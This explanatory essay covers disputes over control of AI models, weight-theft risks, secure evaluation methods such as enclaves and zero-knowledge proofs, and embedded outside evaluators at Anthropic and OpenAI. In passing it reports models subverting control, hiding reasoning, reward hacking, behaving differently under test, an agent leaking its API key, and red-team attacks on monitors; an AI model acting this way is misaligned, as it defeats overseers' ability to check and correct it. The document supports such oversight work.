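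The department's case rested mainly on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection. In the lawsuit, Michael added that Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If true, that would be a serious drawback for an army in combat. Thayer (2026) makes the broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a mission-critical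 supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly for the company. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising the administration and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that this did not describe Anthropic. She noted that the department had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin set aside the designation before her and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

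On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the definition does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, arguing that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", limit the law to deceptive acts. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would likewise have to accept the government's terms or risk a designation.

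The majority also responded to Anthropic's claim that it had no "kill switch", saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This fairly describes every customer's position. A customer with a fixed copy is safe from changes by the owner, but has to accept the owner's choices whenever it wants a better model. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, a safeguard few customers have, but these tests could miss a rare or well-hidden fault.

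The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has overturned panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

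The department got Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions by negotiating, but threats did not get it to drop the last two. The department never carried out its threat to compel supply, and the designation only excluded Anthropic from the department's systems. The punishment was still severe, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The department could buy from them instead, which was probably its strongest bargaining position. Any customer can do the same if it has kept the cost of switching low.

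### Notice periods, preserved weights and escrow

Notice gives customers time to test a replacement. Three months may be enough to test a chatbot that answers parking questions, but not for a hospital to check thousands of clinical summaries. The owner's promises also allow exceptions, and a notice period could not have protected customers from the government order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline in June 2026. Some customers can get more time. OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period for organisations that rely on older models in ChatGPT.

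In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Investigators could therefore still examine a retired model years after it had harmed a patient, if Anthropic agreed or a court ordered it. But the company did not promise to keep serving the models to customers, and the commitment does not cover what happens to the weights if the company fails.

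Escrow is meant for that situation. In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A model's owner could deposit the weights and the software to run them in the same way. US bankruptcy law lets a customer keep using licensed trade secrets after a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract, so a customer with a suitable licence could continue to run the model, unless it only rented access through an API and had no copy to run.

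Owners would resist this because each deposit creates another place from which someone could steal the weights. The developer of a leading model probably wouldn't agree to it for an ordinary customer. A more practical arrangement would require the cloud host, which already holds a copy, to continue the service for a fixed period after the owner fails, so that customers keep access to the model without receiving the weights.

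### Audit clauses and DORA

A customer can also negotiate a right to check the system. Beyond allowing an audit, a useful clause would require the owner to announce changes to the model and its filters, keep the old version available while the customer tests the new one, report known faults, and share internal test results relevant to the customer's use. The Defense Department's pre-approval tests show that an owner will accept some of this from a big enough buyer.

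The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets minimum terms for technology contracts with banks and other financial firms, so they do not have to rely on bargaining power alone. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The supplier must also give notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and continue it for an adequate transition period when the contract ends. These rules could well cover a model that helps decide who gets a loan, but probably not one that drafts advertisements.

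DORA has no specific rules about weights, training data or retraining tests. It also lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers. An owner could use this to offer certificates and reports instead of access to a model that thousands of customers share. If a bank rents the model from a cloud company, its contract is with that company, so it can audit the owner only if the cloud company's contract with the owner passes on that right. DORA therefore gives a bank a much stronger claim to records and advance warning than to white-box access.

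### Open-weight models as an alternative

A customer who runs an open-weight model can avoid most of these problems. If the developer goes bankrupt, the model keeps working, and the customer's chats are not among the assets for sale.

The customer then has to do the owner's work. The European university hospital that built an assistant on Qwen3-235B needed machines that could hold the model's 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 470 gigabytes, which nearly fills six processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and processing notes takes more. Storing the weights with less precision saves memory but can change the answers. The hospital also needs people to maintain filters, fix faults like those at Anthropic and test any new version. It gives up some ability too, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

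The best open-weight models are Chinese, and US House committee chairs warned about them in November 2026. A model on a company's own servers does not send data to its developer merely because the developer is Chinese. The risk of a hidden bias or deliberate flaw is harder to dismiss, since even black-box audits aimed at finding a planted loyalty have missed it. However, a closed model could have the same flaw, and its customers would have fewer ways to look for it. Replacing any model can also be slow. The Defense Department allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that dependence on any one model is a problem, whoever made it.

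A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, which protects customers but can endanger other people. If somebody discovers that a closed model will help with a biological weapon, its owner can add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone use it or delete the old one, as Meta found when copies of Llama spread. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to find such dangers before release, when they know least about how people will use the model.

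## The case for secrecy, and ways to check a model without disclosing it

Owners have serious reasons for keeping models closed, and some protect the public as well as the company. But each reason counts against only some kinds of access. The risk that somebody steals the weights is a good reason not to send an auditor a copy, but a poor one for hiding how often a model makes mistakes in clinical summaries.

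### The owners' reasons

A theft of weights would be almost impossible to undo. The thief could run the model without the owner's filters, train away its refusals and pass on copies that the owner could not withdraw. If the model were as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, the theft would endanger people who had never used it. Access meant for researchers has already led to one leak of weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Someone then published the whole model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

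The risk of theft is a strong reason not to give outsiders a copy of the model, and a weaker reason not to allow any access that returns large amounts of data from inside it. It is little reason to restrict queries. The answers to 10,000 queries, at about 1,000 tokens each, come to roughly 40 megabytes of text, while the weights of Qwen3-235B take up 470 gigabytes, almost 12,000 times as much.

An intruder inside the owner's systems is more dangerous than a tester. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues write that Anthropic limits how much data can leave its servers, which makes copying the weights slow. But the company can't easily restrict the model's answers, which can amount to about a terabyte a day, and an intruder could disguise pieces of the weights as answers. To detect this, the researchers propose having a verifier recompute what the model should have written, with the same random numbers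 the model used to choose its words, and flag answers that don't match.

Owners also want to avoid helping rivals. Training methods, data sources and records of failed experiments could save a competitor much of the cost of building a similar model. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the hardware and software in the company's AI data centres. The risk of helping rivals is a reason not to publish outside-the-box information, and xAI relies on it in its challenge to California's disclosure law. It is a weaker reason not to show the same records in confidence to an assessor who does not compete with the owner. It is barely a reason to refuse queries or retraining tests, which reveal little about how the owner made the model.

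Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, as Stanford's Alpaca team did. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Raw reasoning and word probabilities make good training material, so this risk is a reason not to offer them to every customer, but it is a weaker reason to refuse them to assessors. The owner knows who its assessors are and can log and cap their requests, whereas a dishonest rival can use ordinary accounts.

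A list of prompts that defeat a model's filters helps criminals until the owner fixes the filters, and an assessor's login to an unfiltered version is worth stealing. These dangers justify guarding logins closely and delaying publication of a fault until the owner has had time to fix it, but they don't justify keeping the assessor from looking for faults.

A broader argument for secrecy is that it protects the return on investment. Training a leading model costs a great deal before it earns anything, and investors would have less reason to pay for the next one if competitors could copy the last one cheaply. That is a good argument against any disclosure that makes copying easier. Publishing a model's error rate does not make the model easier to copy. Doing so might cost the owner some sales, but only because customers would know more about what they were buying.

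Owners already share secrets with outsiders when business requires it. Amazon's cloud division holds copies of the models it hosts, and contractors help with training. Owners can fairly say that each additional outsider adds some risk. Hurel and colleagues mention an Anthropic contractor that left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning in a folder open to anyone.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

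Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access would help someone do various kinds of harm. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
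|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or activations | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk, with permission to change the model carrying the most and queries and test results the least overall. They warn that stolen logins, and accounts that stay open after a project ends, make every other risk worse. They suggest controls that include hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and checks on an assessor's security before the work starts.

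The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google paid for the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real cases involve criminals, employees or suppliers, so the matrix shows what an attacker could do with an assessor's access but not how often this happens.

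The high rating for tampering also depends on how the owner sets up the test. If an assessor retrains a separate copy on an isolated server, and the owner deletes that copy afterwards, the assessor can't change the model that customers use. Somebody might still steal the retrained copy, which would be more dangerous than the original because it no longer refuses harmful requests. But retraining is one of the best ways to find hidden abilities, so it makes more sense to isolate the copy than to forbid the test.

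### Two security incidents at METR

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, shows how well an evaluator can keep secrets. Companies give it access to unreleased models and sometimes tell it about their training methods, release dates and internal incidents. It lets only some of its staff see this material. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that had occurred earlier in the year.

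In March a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a fault in the app silently switched off its login check. Attackers found the open server, asked an agent for its API key, and got it. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of text and often cause strange errors. The key had no spending limit. It worked only for public models, so the attackers got only what they could have bought.

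In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to leading models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer, and a bug let outsiders reach unpublished results. The database was supposed to hold only material from public models, but some transcripts from sensitive models were in it too. After the warning, METR took the service down, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

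METR's account supports the owners' worry that evaluators attract attackers and make mistakes. The barriers worked in March. Before the attack in May, a filing error had put sensitive material where the barriers did not protect it, and METR was fortunate that the attackers missed it. METR reported these incidents itself, and several AI companies saw the account before publication and prompted small changes in wording. An outside security firm checked the findings on the first incident.

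METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems. An owner can reduce the risk further by keeping sensitive material off the evaluator's machines.

### Structured access through a research API

Under structured access, an assessor can analyze a model without receiving its weights. The owner sets up a server that can run approved procedures on the weights, and the assessor sends it instructions and receives limited results.

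Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model works out patients' ethnicity from notes that never mention it. The assessor sends 2,000 sets of notes, with each patient's ethnicity listed separately, and asks the server to train a probe on the activations of one layer. The server runs the notes through the model, records the activations, trains the probe on half of them and tests it on the rest. It then deletes the activations and returns only the probe's accuracy.

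The limit on results matters because raw activations can give the weights away. At many points a model multiplies a list x of d numbers by one of its tables of weights, W, to get a new list, y = Wx. A tester who could see both lists for d sufficiently different inputs could put the x lists side by side in a table X and the y lists in a table Y. Then Y = WX, so

W = YX⁻¹

For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, 8,192 pairs of lists would reveal every weight, while a probe's accuracy reveals almost nothing about the weights.

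Owners and researchers would have to agree on what such a server should offer. Hurel and colleagues cite Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, who in 2023 divided model access into categories that include sampling answers, inspecting the model, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They found "little clarity regarding the functionality that would be most useful for researchers". A fixed set of functions is easy to secure, but it can't include methods invented later. Assessors could use new methods if they were allowed to send their own code, but the owner would then have to check that the code doesn't hide model weights in its results.

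Some assessors need to read large amounts of material themselves. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to read the raw reasoning of unfinished versions of a model in bulk. To protect the developer's secrets, Apollo's staff would use machines that the developer controls, with tight limits on outgoing data.

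Structured access protects the owner much better than the assessor. The owner sees every test and could train its next model on the questions. The assessor also has to trust that the server ran the right procedure on the right model.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave protects both sides. It is a part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read, because the processor keeps its memory encrypted. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed fingerprint, called an attestation, lets people elsewhere check what software the enclave is running.

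For an audit, the owner and the assessor first agree on the program that the enclave will run. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the machine has loaded that program and no other. The owner then sends the weights and the assessor sends the test questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The program runs the questions through the model and sends the answers to the recipients both sides agreed on. Since the owner never sees the questions, it can't do what Meta did when it gave special treatment to the Japanese regulators' searches for scam ads.

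In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies, reported what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary language model. According to MINT Research, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, supplied unused questions from its safety test, AILuminate. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, provided the system that connected the model and the questions. The enclave was in Google's own cloud. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions about content that is harmful in Singapore.

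Agreeing on the program was hard because an owner's software for running a model and an assessor's software for grading it may both contain trade secrets. The team split the code into small pieces and let each side hide some of them. A checking tool allows the hidden pieces to call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. An assessor can then approve code without reading all of it.

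The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rebuilding the Gemini software from openly available parts was too much work, so some proprietary code remained that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also signed and verified the attestations itself, and outsiders cannot rebuild its enclave software to confirm that it matches the published version. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google somewhat, though much less than if it had sent its questions through the API.

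The pilot showed that the method can work on a commercial model, but the partners published no score, so the public learned nothing about Gemini's safety. It was an advance on a similar trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used the old GPT-2 model and five sample questions. Flash-Lite fitted on one processor, but larger models will need enclaves that span many. Using measurements by the chip maker NVIDIA, the partners estimated the extra computing at under 5%. They found that the main expense was legal agreements and code review, which should fall if later audits can reuse the same contracts and code.

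An enclave also shifts some trust to the chip's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the enclave's security depends on the manufacturer's keys and software, and on the chip not leaking information in other ways, such as through its timing. The method also ties an owner to particular processors and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Owners have their own uses for enclaves. Anthropic has studied them as a way to protect its weights and its users' data, and has suggested that such a system might one day run only requests signed by a safety filter.

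Testing a model in an enclave doesn't show that customers get the same model. The owner could run its public service in enclaves too, and let customers compare the fingerprint of the model they are using with that of the tested model. It could also prove mathematically which model produced an answer.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement is that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer to a particular request.

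The owner starts by publishing a commitment to the weights, which is a short string computed from them with a hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string, so the owner can't later switch to other weights unnoticed. Hashing random numbers along with the weights keeps the string from revealing anything about the weights.

After the model answers a request, the owner's computers build a proof. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. A customer could check an answer by repeating all of it, but would need the weights and as much computing power as the owner used. A well-known shortcut shows how to check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the owner claims that C = AB, where each table has n rows and n columns. Calculating AB in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. The checker instead picks a list r of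 n random numbers and tests whether

Cr = A(Br)

This takes only about 3n² multiplications, roughly 2,700 times fewer when n = 8,192. The two sides always match if the claim is true, but if any number in C is wrong, they match with probability at most 1/p, where p is the number of values in the proof's number system. In a 64-bit system, a false claim would pass less than once in 10¹⁹ tries.

Proof systems extend this idea to the whole calculation, including steps other than multiplication. The checker can't see the tables, so the owner also commits to the intermediate numbers and reveals only a few random combinations of them, masked to hide the weights. A hash of the commitments determines which combinations are revealed, so the owner can't choose convenient ones.

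To verify the answer, the customer runs a program that checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer. The program needs neither the weights nor special hardware.

### FlashProve

Proofs of this kind used to be far too slow for large models. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary from FAR.AI, reports that they have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but that the gap has been closing over the past two years. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released in November.

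Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the prover's work. The prover ran on one H100, a high-end NVIDIA processor, with 24 ordinary processor cores. The figures in the table come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

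| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proving one request alone | About 17 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking the proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Computing time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

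Few owners would pay 72 times the usual computing cost to prove every answer. But FlashProve builds its proofs after the model has answered, so a regulator could pick requests at random and demand proofs only for those. Proving one request in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing bill. If an owner had used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, a regulator who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one answer that the owner could not prove.

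That plan works only if an honest owner can always produce a proof, and at present it can't. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the results can vary slightly with the order of the calculations. FlashProve instead proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that in Anthropic's tests on two sets of texts, this version's most probable next token differed from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A missing proof might therefore mean either that the owner cheated or that the two versions disagreed. The owner could avoid this problem by serving customers the whole-number version, if they accepted its slightly different answers.

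Solberg lists other restrictions. The request and answer together can be at most 1,024 tokens long, or around 750 words, which is too short for many patients' notes. By default a proof checks only one token, the most probable next one, so the speed of 110 tokens per second refers mostly to text the model has read. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check the random choices models usually make between likely words, and it does not detect when somebody has cut an answer short. Solberg developed a competing system, but anyone can check these limits in the published code.

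Solberg's own system, Sable, checks whole answers, including the random choices, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, in 92.5 seconds for about six cents. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model. Sable therefore currently suits only open-weight models.

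Song, an independent researcher, objects to proofs that cover a stand-in for the model instead of the model itself. His design checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point calculation and allows for rounding errors. It also covers hidden instructions and hidden reasoning, so an owner could not secretly reduce either. However, its guarantee is weaker, because with the default settings an owner could do just under half of the calculation wrongly and still pass every time. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, would affect far more than half. He has tested the design mainly on small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took seven and a half minutes.

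FlashProve's software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the method is sound and hides the weights. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, and nobody has formally verified the prover. Model owners have the most reason to worry about a fault in the prover, because it could leak information about the weights but would not make a correct verifier accept a false claim.

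### What a proof establishes

A valid proof from FlashProve shows that the committed model gave the answer, but not that the model is safe or that the answer is true. A dangerous model can produce valid proofs just as easily as a safe one, and a hospital could hold a valid proof for a summary that states the wrong dose.

Proofs are much more useful when combined with testing. An assessor could test a model in an enclave and publish the model's commitment with the results. Customers could then check that their answers came from the same weights, which they cannot do now. Razzaq reports that Anthropic suggests a similar use for regulators, who could make sure that companies serve only approved models. Anthropic's list of uses also includes letting an AI company detect tampering with its own servers and letting regulators confirm that hardware is answering requests, which could help enforce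 limits on the pace of AI development.

### Which objections remain

An owner who refuses an independent test because the weights might leak now has to explain why neither a research API nor an enclave would be enough. The answer that nobody has tried such checks no longer holds for small models, but it may still be reasonable for the largest ones, because the pilot used a single processor and FlashProve handles only short texts.

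The technical methods offer less protection against copying a model through its outputs. AVERI could read Gemini's answers, and an assessor in its position could in theory train another model on them. Capping the number of questions protects against this better than cryptography does. None of the methods can keep a discovered weakness secret from everyone, because a test is only useful if somebody reads the results. Reporting the weakness confidentially to the owner and publishing it later limits the danger to the time it takes to fix the fault.

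Training records are harder to check. An enclave could search an owner's training data for a hospital's patient notes and return only the number of matches, so the owner would not have to reveal where it got the rest of the data. But the owner supplies the data and could leave some out. A commitment published during training would expose later changes to the files, but not data left out from the start. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers are also trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to facts about training, such as how much computing power it used.

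No proof can show what a company's staff knew or why they decided to release a model. Apollo Research wants outsiders to review a developer's choices during training, including which warning signs it saw and how it responded. According to MINT Research, Apollo argues that each correction may be reasonable on its own, but that together they teach a model to hide its bad reasoning. An assessor can discover this only by reading internal documents and questioning the people involved, and will inevitably learn some of the owner's secrets. The owner then has to rely on a confidentiality agreement and on its judgment about whom to let in.

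## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators can study internal records and unreleased models, and some can question employees. They have this access only because the company invited them, and their contract determines what they may see and publish.

### Tests shortly before release

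Outside testing has usually been brief and done shortly before a model's release. The owner invites an evaluator and sets the confidentiality terms. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI values such tests partly as protection against "self-confirmation", since a company's own testers may find what they expect to find.

Evaluators often have very little time, such as the week or less they had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can run tests they have already prepared, but they have little time to investigate a strange result.

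Terms also vary from one test to the next, which makes the results hard to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions outside evaluators should work under. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A standard like this helps readers notice poor terms but cannot force a model's owner to offer better ones.

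METR had already gone beyond product testing before the autumn. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees for an October 2025 review of the company's report on sabotage by its models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

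In another report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), which reviewed the report with some inside knowledge, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

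METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. After Anthropic prepared changes to its report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original to readers.

### Risks that arise before release

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues for more access because tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Whether the company catches this depends on how it monitors the model and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

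Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The problem arose long before the final version, so Apollo concludes that testing that version could not have caught it.

Outsiders have usually tested AI models around the time of release, but some models may never be released. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model would miss any test tied to release, even though it may be writing the company's code every day.

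Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had something to gain, but its case against testing only the final version is still strong. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that during one kind of training, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell when such a change began.

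Not every evaluator needs to work inside the company. An owner could give outsiders access to a series of checkpoints through an API, which even the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels includes. Working inside the company is more useful for finding out whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when an alarm goes off.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that each leading AI company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down.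 He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the proposal without waiting for other companies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same kind of access. Both companies also signed a White House accord that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says the six employees can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

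Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's reasoning. Anthropic wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to be experts who know how tests of AI models can go wrong, and to hold no equity in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

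*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic kept the right to remove material from an assessor's public report. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes this as authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish its conclusions, but perhaps not all the findings that support them.

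### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activity of models. The four organisations have different tasks and very different amounts of freedom.

Apollo has the broadest task. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind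 it would be detectable.

The last of these claims matters to all the others, because a search that found no attempts at subversion would mean much less if a model could plan them without leaving visible signs. Apollo will be able to study selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. It will also get the computing power to run its own tests.

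METR plans two assessments. The first concerns OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can sample checkpoints and transcripts from the run, along with the records of OpenAI's monitors, to look for bad behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. The second will test the monitors and follows an exercise that METR published in October. In that exercise, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

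Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to their raw reasoning. It will also be able to see selected internal tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

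Goodfire will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may be useful, but it gives the public little independent evidence. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

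The table compares the main terms at the two companies. The arrangements at OpenAI differ by assessor.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Open to view | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, data, tests and monitoring records, depending on the assessor |
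| Payment | METR accepts none, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce accepts none, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information |
| Employee interviews | METR held about fifteen for its autumn assessment | Apollo may talk freely only to approved employees |
| Publication | METR publishes its own conclusions, with no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

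The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because Transluce can't tell the public if it finds that one of these models deceives its users inside OpenAI. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That should at least stop OpenAI's management from keeping a bad result from the board.

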